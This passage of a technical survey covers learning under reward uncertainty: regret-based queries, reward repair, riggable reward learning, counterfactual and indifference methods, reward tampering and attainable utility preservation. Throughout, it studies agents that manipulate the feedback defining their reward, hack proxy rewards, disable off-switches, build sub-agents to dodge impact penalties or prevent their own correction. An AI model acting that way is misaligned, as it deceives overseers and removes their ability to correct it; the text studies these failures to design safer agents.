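Each of the last three rows gives the same answer whether or not B is first multiplied by 10, but their answers differ from one another, and each depends on something that looks irrelevant. Dividing by the range, as *STARC* does, makes the answer depend on the worst available policy. Adding a policy that makes 10 deliveries but breaks 20 vases, which nobody would choose, widens the range under B from 6 to 54 and raises the probability of Fast from 23% to 73%. Setting Idle to 0 makes the answer depend on the choice of Idle as the reference policy. Scaling the weights makes it depend on units, so counting vases in pairs would change it.

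Another reply is to ask the owner questions that fix the scale. Decision analysts use the standard gamble, which offers a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. If the best outcome counts as 1 and the worst as 0, someone who prefers the guaranteed outcome to a 70% chance of the best one values it at 0.7 or more. Every feasible reward then gives the same values to those two outcomes, so multiplying one reward by 10 would break the shared scale. This still assumes that the gap between the two outcomes matters equally whichever reward is true. The robot example makes a similar assumption by giving every delivery 1 point under both A and B.

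### Asking only about rewards that matter

So far the planner commits to a policy and learns nothing more about the reward. An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can lower the guaranteed expected return. In a single state, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the planner doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, choosing at random each time guarantees an expected return of 5, and no policy guarantees more. If the agent could see its rewards, it would learn which action is better after one try, and the guarantee would rise to 9.5. When only the agent's owner knows the true reward, the agent can't observe it and has to ask.

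Regan and Boutilier use bound queries, in which they ask whether *r*(*s*, *a*) is at least *b*. They set *b* halfway between the current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. They can pose the same question as a standard gamble, a choice between two prospects, which people find easier than naming a number.

The robot's halfway question is whether a broken vase is at least as bad as 1.5 lost deliveries. Careful is the best policy whenever the penalty is above 1, so a "yes" is enough to choose Careful with a worst regret of zero, even though the penalty could still be anything from 1.5 to 3. After a "no", the best blend chooses Fast with probability 2/3 and has a worst regret of 1.

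With many uncertain rewards, the planner must also decide which one to ask about. A simple rule picks the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's preferred rule multiplies the width of each interval, Δ(*s*, *a*), by how often the current policy *f* or the adversary's policy *g* visits the pair, and asks about the pair with the highest score:

max { f(s, a) Δ(s, a), g(s, a) Δ(s, a) }

If neither policy ever enters the attic, the reward for being there does not affect the regret, so the rule gives that reward a score of zero, however wide its interval.

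They tested both rules on 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and 50 unknown rewards. A computer drew a true reward and answered the queries according to it. They paired each rule with both minimax regret and maximin as criteria for choosing policies. Minimax regret with the frequency-weighted rule did best. On average, it took fewer than 100 queries to reduce maximum regret to zero, which proves the policy optimal. The policy was close to optimal before 50 queries, and the rest went into proving that it was optimal.

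At the end, 67.8% of the original uncertainty remained, measured as the total length of the intervals. The widest-interval rule cut this to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly, because much of the information it gathered did not affect the choice of policy. The frequency-weighted rule produced no questions about most state-action pairs and up to eight about each of a few. Except in the early stages, it even produced better worst-case returns than the procedures that maximised worst-case return, because its questions removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

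A second test concerned a computing centre that divides three units of resources between two servers as demand changes. It had 90 states and 10 actions, giving 900 state-action pairs. Each query requires heavy computation to find out how much a server gains from a given allocation. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered about 106 different pairs, or 12% of the total. Under the maximin procedure with the same kind of weighting, queries covered about 68% of the pairs.

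The simulated users in these tests always answered correctly. With real people, one wrong answer could remove the true reward from ℛ, and the regret bound would no longer cover it. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work.

### Larger problems

The subproblem becomes easier if the planner has a list of the policies the adversary might use. These are the nondominated policies, each of which is best for at least one feasible reward. With *g* fixed, finding the worst reward is an ordinary linear program, so the planner can solve one for each policy on the list. Regan and Boutilier published a method for building the list in 2010, and it took far longer to run than everything that came after it.

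Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, sped this up by dividing the feasible reward set into regions, one for each nondominated policy. Each region contains the rewards for which its policy is best. In the robot's one-dimensional set, Fast is best for penalties from 0 to 1 and Careful is best for those from 1 to 3. Idle becomes best only above 7, which is outside the set.

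A policy is optimal if no change of action in any state would improve it. Each such condition is a linear inequality in the reward, so the region of rewards for which a policy is optimal has flat sides. The algorithm starts at any feasible reward, finds an optimal policy there and works out the sides of its region. It then steps just across each side, solves the planning problem again, and adds the resulting policy to the list if it is new. The list is complete when no neighbouring regions remain to explore. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nondominated policies, whereas the 2010 method slows down as its list gets longer.

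The number of policies can be enormous, so Oh and Kim also tried an approximate version that follows random straight lines across the map. They compared it with an approximate version of the earlier method on problems with 64 states, 5 actions and about 10,700 nondominated policies. The new version got within 5% of the true minimax regret in 26 seconds, while the earlier method took 243. The new version got within 1% in 33 seconds, which the earlier method failed to do in 20 minutes. The new version was less selective, collecting about 730 policies for the 5% result where the earlier method needed 72. In these problems, too, only four numbers determined the reward function, far fewer than the 320 needed if every state-action pair had a separate unknown reward.

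Oh and Kim cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that finding a minimax-regret policy under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to be fast on every problem. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that finding a deterministic minimax-regret policy is also NP-hard for a finite list of possible environments, which may differ in rewards or transitions.

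Lutz and colleagues also question whether the planner should settle on one compromise. A rescue team may learn which roads are blocked just before it sets out, too late to train for a new plan but in time to choose between plans it has practised. Their algorithm prepares a fixed number of policies so that in every case at least one of them has low regret. On every benchmark, adding a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, often to nearly zero. With both Fast and Careful ready, the parcel robot would have no regret under A or B, provided somebody finds out which reward is true before the shift begins.

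### Asking what would follow if a reward were true

Most people find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to answer questions about the reward for one action in one state. Regan and Boutilier suggested asking people to compare trajectories, which are complete records of what an agent did, and many later methods do this. It is difficult to find two trajectories whose comparison gives useful information about the reward.

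*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates these pairs from rewards that might be true. It assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as its length and the distance it covers on grass, and keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights. Before each question, it draws many sets of weights from this distribution, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and plans the trajectory that would be best if each set were the true one. It then shows the user the pair whose comparison should most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. If A and B were both still plausible, the parcel robot might show its owner a Fast trip and a Careful one.

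In a house without vases, the same trip is best under both A and B, so a comparison gives no information about which is correct. CRED therefore also searches over simulated environments, changing the terrain of a road or the objects on a table, to find one where the sampled rewards lead to different behaviour.

Users don't always choose consistently, so the system assumes that they prefer trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 with probability

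exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards. In this formula the scale of the reward has a meaning, because it expresses how reliable the answers are. With a difference of 1 point, the user picks the better trajectory 73% of the time. Multiplying the reward by 10 makes that almost certain. Tung and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1, which also limits how reliable the system can take its users to be.

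CRED was tested with ten simulated users in each of three tasks (landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table and delivering food through a street network). The estimated rewards reached correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true ones. A method that planned only for its average estimate of the weights levelled off at a correlation of around 0.6. Removing either the sampled rewards or the environment search made learning slower or less accurate.

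In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task for each method. The median correlation with CRED was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for navigation, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. The difference for the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental effort with CRED. The researchers had told them what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study tested how well people could convey a given preference, not whether the system could discover participants' own preferences.

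CRED applies the word "counterfactual" to the reward itself, which is rare, but it doesn't use regret to choose or score its questions. It tries to learn the full set of weights, while Regan and Boutilier's rule leaves most of the reward unknown by design. The better approach depends on whether the robot will stay in the same environment. Once the owner has said that a vase is worth at least 1.5 deliveries, Careful is the right policy in this house. In another house, avoiding one breakage might require giving up two deliveries, and the robot would have to ask again.

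### Repairing a reward instead of learning it

Both methods start with little knowledge of the reward. In practice designers often have a reward function that is roughly right and goes wrong in a few places. Such a function is a proxy reward: the agent optimises it in place of the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy and learn only a correction:

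repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

where *g* is now a neural network that adjusts the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a*. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, also needs a reference policy, which can be mediocre. In each round it trains an agent on the repaired reward, asks for comparisons between that agent's trajectories and those of the reference policy, and updates the correction.

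Suppose reward A is the proxy, B is the true reward and Idle is the reference policy. Training on A produces Fast. The owner prefers Idle, which has a return of 0 under B compared with Fast's −2, although A ranks Fast higher. If the correction to A is a penalty for each broken vase, that penalty must be more than 2.5 points to match the owner's preference. Any penalty between 2.5 and 7 makes Careful the best policy, so comparing Fast with a robot that does nothing can be enough to find the right behaviour.

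The same answer would also fit a bonus for staying in the dock. The method discourages this through the loss that it minimises when it fits the correction:

loss = error in predicting the preferences + λ₁ × (corrections to pairs that the proxy ranked correctly)² + λ₂ × (corrections to the preferred trajectory in pairs that it ranked wrongly)²

The λ₁ term discourages changes to the proxy reward where it already matches human preferences. The λ₂ term favours lowering the reward of the rejected trajectory over raising that of the preferred one. This suits proxies that give too much reward to bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual case. Both terms fade over time, so the method can recover if that assumption is wrong.

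One version of the method has a bound on its cumulative regret, the total shortfall under the true reward over all rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound grows in proportion to √*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose according to the same probability formula as in CRED. It also requires an addition to the algorithm, which must keep track of every policy that could still be optimal and, when the usual comparison would reveal too little, compare the two policies about which it is most uncertain.

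Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left this step out of their experiments because it is impractical with complex rewards, so the bound doesn't cover the version they tested. For that version, they prove a weaker result, that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This proof assumes error-free answers from people who judge trajectories by regret, whereas the simulated answers in the experiments were noisy and followed total reward. A policy can also meet this guarantee without improving on the reference. If the correction overshoots and subtracts 8 points per vase, the robot stays in its dock, the next comparison is between two idle robots, and nothing more changes. The robot is then exactly as good as its reference and still has a regret of 4 under B.

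The experiments used four simulated tasks in which earlier researchers had found reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the proxy reward by behaving in ways that score badly on the true reward. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy rewards high average speed, and the trained cars block a slip road to keep motorway traffic moving. The other tasks involve pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small grid world where the agent waters tomatoes. Each method ran three times per task. After two updates, the repair method had a higher true return than every alternative in three tasks, and in the traffic task it matched a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it equalled or beat every alternative and outperformed its reference policy in all four tasks. It still equalled or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random.

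In the traffic and pandemic tasks, agents trained on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair did as well or better. In the insulin task, the extra training eventually made the patients' results worse, probably because the agent began to behave in ways that no comparison had covered.

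## Agents designed to take other rewards into account (2017 onward)

Regan and Boutilier's planner cannot change the answers it gets when it asks about the reward, but an agent that keeps learning its reward while it works may be able to. If a person's feedback determines which reward function applies, the agent can score higher by steering that feedback than by doing the task well. Some methods remove this incentive by scoring the agent with a reward function that its actions cannot change. Attainable utility preservation instead makes the agent cautious, so that it does little lasting damage while its reward function is still wrong.

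### Asking a parent which reward applies

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* illustrates the problem with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer, "banker" or "doctor", as its reward function. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so the child gets 10 if it ends up with the banker reward and 1 if it ends up with the doctor reward. If the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it learns nothing by asking. It can still choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks its mother to get the higher reward.

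In a variant of the example, asking the mother costs 1 point under both rewards.

| The child asks | Return under the banker reward | Return under the doctor reward | Reward it ends up with | Score it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child still asks its mother, because 9 is more than 1. But asking the father is better by 1 point under both the banker reward and the doctor reward, so the child's choice has a regret of 1 whichever reward is the true one.

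The last column is faulty because its two numbers come from different reward functions, whose returns have no common zero point. If the doctor reward gave 20 more points whatever the child did, the last column would contain 9 and 21 and the child would ask its father, even though the regrets would stay the same.

The paper defines the general problem using the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by the probability that the agent will end up with each one. A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change this average, and unriggable if, at every stage, the average is the same whatever the agent does next. The child's process is riggable because the average is the banker reward if the child asks its mother and the doctor reward if it asks its father.

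With an unriggable process and two candidate rewards, every policy has the same chance of leading to each reward. Adding 20 points to one reward therefore raises every policy's score equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The paper proves that a score-maximising agent with an unriggable process never accepts a sure loss. For any riggable process, however, one can replace the candidate rewards, without changing anything else about the process, so that the best-scoring policy does accept a sure loss. Whether a riggable process is harmless therefore depends on its particular rewards.

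### Manipulation that leaves the odds unchanged

An agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play in a game of chess. Normally the agent earns a point if it wins, but before the toss it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, it has an even chance of getting the reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

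A stronger condition excludes this. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment fixes the probability of each reward, and the agent's observations only help it work out which environment it is in. For every reward *R* and every complete history *h* of actions and observations,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's policy has no effect on P(*R* | μ).

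If the child knows that its parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because one career is right and either parent can reveal which. If instead all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, since each parent says "banker" half the time, but it is not uninfluenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the mother's answer would make the banker reward certain and the father's would make the doctor reward certain, so no fixed probability fits both answers.

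The paper also proves that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, but the matching process can involve strange rewards. When the four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, the reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker", and an equal mix of the two if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from its mother cannot tell which case applies, and the average of the rewards in the two cases is the banker reward.

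### The reward that would have been in the envelope

Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change it. If they instead tell the agent to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own. The paper's remedy is to specify the one that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but the message carries no information about what would otherwise have been there.

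This idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, which the agent never has to follow. The reward that the learning process would have produced under the default policy then scores what the agent really does:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) P(R | h)

where the sum runs over complete histories. The agent's own policy does not appear on the right, so the agent can find out what its reward is but cannot alter it.

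The experiments use a small grid. The agent starts between a pile of money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The agent loses 0.1 points with each step. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the counterfactual agent takes her answer as its reward. The researchers use the same reward to score both agents.

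When the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. The standard agent first walks to the mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, and earns 9.5. The loss of 0.4 is certain, because the detour lowers the total by the same amount under either reward. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father, who is nearer. It expects 5.2 by its own measure, but the mother would have disagreed half the time, so its average under the correct reward is 2.45. The counterfactual agent asks the mother and averages 5.0. If the parents always agree, both agents ask the father and average 5.2.

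The test favours the counterfactual agent, because the default policy and the scoring both follow the mother. If the father's answers were the true reward, the counterfactual agent would still obey the mother, and its average would fall from 5.0 to 2.25.

### A robot that hands out wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out an earlier version of this remedy in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017). Indifference methods adjust an agent's reward so that the agent gains nothing by influencing some event, such as a change to its reward function.

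One example is a robot at a concert. At the door, it can give a customer an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or ask for ID and lose 1 point. A human then checks one customer in a hundred at random. If the robot made a mistake, the human corrects it and the robot loses 1 point. Later the robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 point for serving a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a customer without one. Half the customers are adults, and two customers in three are as old as they look.

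The wristbands are meant to show the robot whom to serve, but the robot decides who gets one. Its best policy is to give everyone a wristband, which earns 0.99 points per customer. Giving them only to people who look adult earns about 0.50.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual replaces the event *X*, "the customer has a wristband", with the event *Y*, "the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID". With π₀ as the default policy of always checking, the calculation is

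I_X(π₀, s) = Σ P(h | s, π₀) I_X(h)

I_Y(h) = Σ P(s | h) I_X(π₀, s)

Here I_X(*h*) is the probability that *X* happened in the history *h*. The first line gives the probability of *X* under the default policy for each starting state *s*. The second averages this over the starting states, according to how likely each is given what the robot has actually seen. The reward is then

I_Y R₀ + (1 − I_Y) R₁

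where R₀ gives 1 point for serving a drink and R₁ takes 1 point away.

The starting state in this example is the customer's age. An ID check always gets an adult a wristband and never gets one for a minor, so I_Y is the probability that the customer is an adult. Handing out a wristband does not change the customer's age, so it does not change I_Y. Serving someone who looks adult now earns about 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, and serving someone who looks younger loses about 1/3 of a point. The best policy gives wristbands and drinks only to customers who look adult. The method removes the reason to hand out false wristbands but does not make the robot better at judging age, so about a third of the people it serves are still minors.

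The default policy earns an average of −1 per customer under the original reward because every check reduces its reward. This does not matter, because the robot uses the policy only to work out what a wristband should mean.

A disadvantage is that the real wristbands no longer affect what the robot does. If staff take one away from a drunken adult, the robot keeps serving that person. For cases where people need actual control, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a causal counterfactual. At the concert, the robot gains reward for serving an adult and loses reward for serving a minor, but only if a human has checked the customer. The robot cannot influence who gets checked and usually cannot tell who has been, so it has to serve every customer as though they had been checked.

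Another of their methods handles a planned change from one reward to another. An agent that foresees the change might try to prevent it, so the designers add a one-time correction to its reward at the moment of the switch. The correction equals the best return the agent could still have expected under the old reward minus the return it now expects under the new one. If the parcel robot switches from reward A to reward B just before a shift, it expects 4 points under B instead of 10 under A, so the correction is 6 and the total stays at 10. Subtracting returns under different rewards is harmless here. Adding 100 points to B would change the correction to −94, and the total would still be 10. One weakness is that deleting the correction mechanism would not lower the agent's expected return, so the agent has no reason to preserve it.

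### The counterfactual agent as an algorithm

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent whose user updates its reward function from time to time. In the paper's example, the agent moves rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its first reward function wrongly favours rocks, and the user corrects this if the agent comes by. The grid also has tiles that let the agent change its own reward function. The best policy for an ordinary agent is to make rocks and diamonds each worth +1 and then collect both.

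The counterfactual agent needs a default policy, a model that predicts both the environment and the user's updates, and a prior probability for each reward function the user might intend. It evaluates a policy in four steps:

1. Simulate the rest of the episode under that policy, including the user's updates.
2. Use Bayes' rule to draw an intended reward function that fits the whole episode, both the part that has happened and the simulated part.
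3. Simulate the episode again from the start, with a user who has this intention and an agent that follows the default policy, and record the reward functions that result from the user's updates.
4. Use these reward functions to score the states from the first simulation.

The agent repeats the steps many times for each policy and chooses the policy with the highest average score. If the default policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the user would have corrected the reward to favour diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues derive this for an optimal agent with an accurate model and do not test it experimentally.

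They also describe a simpler agent that judges every plan by its present reward function, as if that function would never change. This agent has no reason to tamper with its reward or avoid the user, and it also ends up collecting diamonds. However, it cannot prepare for a predictable correction, whereas the counterfactual agent can, for example by leaving alone things that a later reward function might value.

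### What the counterfactual remedy depends on

The default policy can determine which corrections the agent follows. Suppose the parcel robot starts with reward A, and its owner would add the vase penalty only after seeing a broken vase. If the default policy is Idle, no vase would have broken and the owner would never have changed the reward, so the robot keeps optimising A and goes Fast, even after the real owner has seen the damage and switched to B. Its regret under B is 6. If the default is Careful, one vase would have broken and the owner would have added the penalty, so the robot optimises B. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update that would not have happened under the default policy.

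A passive default policy may also provide too little information about the reward. In the grid with the two parents, an agent that has asked nobody gives each reward a probability of one half. If asking nobody were the default, the counterfactual agent would maximise an equal mix of the two rewards, so it would go straight to the money and ignore both parents' answers. A policy that avoids influencing people is likely to give them little to respond to, so the safest default may not be the most informative.

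The agent must also predict how people would have reacted to events that never happened. According to Everitt and colleagues, it can learn to do this if people's reactions follow the same stable causal rules in the real and the imagined case. Even then, ordinary observations may not be enough. Suppose the mother says "banker" half the time. She may have made up her mind long ago, or she may toss a coin when the child asks. In the first case, her answer shows what she would have said under the default policy. In the second, nothing in the starting state determines her answer, so the formula for I_Y gives one half whatever she says, and the child ignores her. Records of her answers can't show which case is true because they fit both equally well.

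Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of its environment. If it does not, they advise calculating the counterfactual with the agent's own model, because the agent's incentives depend on its own beliefs. The agent then sees no way to steer its reward, even if its model is wrong. However, a wrong model can still lead it to the wrong reward.

The remedy still gives the agent a reason to gather information about its reward, and Everitt and colleagues note that it might forcefully interrogate the user to do so. Designers must also settle many details in advance. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concludes that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even an instruction to ask a parent needs exact definitions of "ask" and "parent".

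### Staying able to pursue a corrected reward

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that designers will get the reward wrong, notice the mistake and correct it, perhaps several times. They aim for low regret under the correct reward over this whole process, so the agent's irreversible mistakes matter most. Suppose a factory robot breaks a machine that would have made 100 widgets, and the designers then correct its reward. The robot's regret is 100 when measured from the beginning, but it can be zero when measured from the correction onward, because by then no policy can make widgets.

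Their method, attainable utility preservation, tries to keep the agent able to pursue many different rewards, in the hope that the correct one will benefit too. The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_N, which can be random and need not include the correct reward. For each one, Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the best return that the agent could still achieve under R_i after taking action *a* in state *s*. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

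R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where *R* is the reward the designers wrote and λ sets the level of caution. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, with attainable returns of 10 and 5 if the agent does nothing. An action that changes them to 7 and 6 has a penalty of 3 + 1 = 4. With λ = 0.6, it costs the agent 0.6 × 4/15 = 0.16 points.

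A constant added to an auxiliary reward cancels in the penalty, because each difference there involves only one reward, but it still changes the scale that divides the penalty. With the γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use, adding 1 point per step to an auxiliary reward raises its attainable return by 1/(1 − γ) = 250, which makes the agent less cautious. They keep their auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1. They also suggest dividing by the penalty of some mild action instead, which would remove the dependence on constants.

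The penalty counts gains in attainable returns as well as losses, even though a greater ability to pursue the correct reward may seem desirable. This is because a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve almost nothing under any reward, so disabling the switch increases its attainable returns.

### Results in small and larger worlds

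Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid. The agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. Its reward did not penalise these side effects. They compared the full method with ordinary reinforcement learning, with several altered versions, and with relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

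| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Comparison with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
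| Comparison with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| No planning ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the best achievable returns under different rewards tend to rise and fall together. For example, breaking a machine would lower the best achievable return under most rewards.

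The failures with the vase and the pallet come from the baseline used to calculate the penalty. Comparing with the starting state penalises change that would have happened anyway, so the agent stops the pallet. Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, where the vase falls off the belt and breaks, leads the agent to collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back to reduce the penalty. The full method makes a new comparison between acting and doing nothing at every step, so it counts the rescue only once.

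The version without planning does not stop the agent from disabling the off-switch, because the effect of disabling it comes too late to show up in a one-step comparison. If a single auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now gives an attainable return of 250. Doing nothing for one step gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although staying on is worth about 250 more than shutting down. The full method solves this by simulating several more steps of doing nothing, which it did with a perfect model in the experiments.

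*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports more mixed results from SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agents earned reward for creating or removing certain patterns, and side effects were disturbances to green cells, which did not affect the reward. With a single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration, the method reduced side effects to between 28% and about 75% of those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty. It earned more reward than that algorithm on two of the four tasks, about the same on one and less on the other. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, although using more had helped in the gridworlds, and Turner could not explain the difference. When λ was too high, the agent stopped moving.

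Turner later connected the method to a precise decision problem. The agent has a probability for each possible true reward, and at each step there is a chance *p* that the designers tell it which one is right. Until they do, the best policy maximises

(1 − p) × (expected reward in the current state) + p × (expected best return from that state)

with future steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. The expectations are over the possible true rewards. As with Savage's table once the probabilities are known, this policy also has the lowest expected regret. Unlike attainable utility preservation, though, the formula favours greater ability to pursue rewards, and Turner warns that an agent might increase this ability by preventing its own correction.

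The original method also has practical problems. Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that it requires the best achievable returns for every auxiliary reward, offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and does not guarantee how often side effects will occur.

### Doing nothing as the point of comparison

Regret compares the agent's behavior with the best policy, while attainable utility preservation compares it with doing nothing. A parcel robot that stays in its dock therefore never receives a penalty, although its regret is 10 under reward A and 4 under reward B.

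The penalty and regret can favour opposite actions. Suppose the house is on fire and the robot can carry the vases outside. Under an auxiliary reward for intact vases, saving them changes the attainable return from 0 to 10, so the rescue has a penalty of 10 before scaling. If the true reward gives the vases the same value, leaving them to burn has a regret of 10. Doing nothing is also a poor standard of safety for a system already in motion. For a car on a motorway, it means letting go of the wheel.

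An agent may also be able to exploit the step-by-step comparison by building a second agent. The post *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* argues that this completely undermines such penalties. Once the second agent exists, the first can do nothing at every step, which matches the baseline, so its penalty is zero whatever the second agent does. The argument assumes that the first agent gains enough to make building the second one worthwhile.

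Regret does not have this loophole if it counts all the consequences of a policy, including those of any machine the agent builds. But calculating regret requires knowing the true reward, and Turner and colleagues designed their method for people who do not yet know it.

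## Measuring how different two rewards are by the regret between them (2017 onward)

A designer who doesn't yet know the true reward can still prepare for it by recording what each policy does in a form that works with any later reward. Visitation frequencies do this, but a large environment has too many state-action pairs to list. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, used a short list of features instead, such as the parcels delivered and vases broken at each step. The reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* is then a weighted sum of the features,

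r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w

where φ is the list of features and *w* the list of weights. For each policy π, the agent learns ψ^π(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows π from then on. These totals are the policy's successor features, and they give the value of an action under any weights:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w

At the start of a shift, the parcel robot's totals are (10, 4) for Fast and (7, 1) for Careful. Reward A has weights (1, 0) and reward B has weights (1, −3). The dot product of the totals and the weights gives each return in the delivery table.

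The agent can also combine its stored policies. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Q^πᵢ(s, a)

Barreto and colleagues call this generalised policy improvement. If the values are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored policy from every state. It can do better than all of them, for example by moving like Fast in an empty hall and like Careful in a room full of vases.

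Suppose each stored policy is the best one for some weights *w*ⱼ. Barreto and colleagues proved that under new weights *w*, the combined policy falls short of the best possible return by at most

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × min over j of ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

where φ_max is the greatest length of the feature list at any step and ε is the largest error in the stored values. With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1, exact values and a stored policy whose weights are 0.1 away, the loss is at most 2 points. A designer can therefore limit regret over a whole region of possible rewards by preparing policies for enough points in it.

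They tested this in a building of four rooms, where the agent picked up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, giving 250 tasks in a row. Agents with successor features averaged more than twice the return of an agent that reused old policies without them, which in turn averaged about twice the return of an agent using ordinary Q-learning. In a second test, a simulated arm practised reaching four targets and also got better at reaching eight others.

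### Why numerical closeness is a poor guide

The bound depends on the distance between two lists of weights, which can be large even when the rewards rank all policies the same way. Multiplying B by 10 moves its weights about 28 units without changing its ranking of any two policies. The distance can also be tiny when the rewards are opposites. The weights (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are only 0.02 apart, but Fast is best under the first and Idle is best under the second. Choosing Idle when Fast is best loses 0.1 points, which is within the bound but is everything the robot could have earned. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues make the same point about any reward *R* that scores some policies higher than others. *R* and *cR* can be arbitrarily far apart if the positive number *c* is large enough, and ε*R* and −ε*R* can be arbitrarily close if ε is small enough.

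Accuracy on a test set has a different weakness, which is that an agent optimising the learned reward may go to places the test data don't cover. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), using a reward they built called Mirage. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of a wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Experts almost never go there and agents moving at random rarely do, so data from either would make Mirage look accurate. Agents trained on Mirage averaged −30.4 under the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

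Training an agent on the learned reward and watching what it does can also give false reassurance. Suppose the owner wants the parcel robot to wait in the kitchen, with the hall as second choice and the cellar as third, but the learned reward swaps the hall and the cellar. The robot waits in the kitchen and passes the test. If someone later locks the kitchen, it goes to the cellar instead of the hall.

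### Changes that leave every ranking alone

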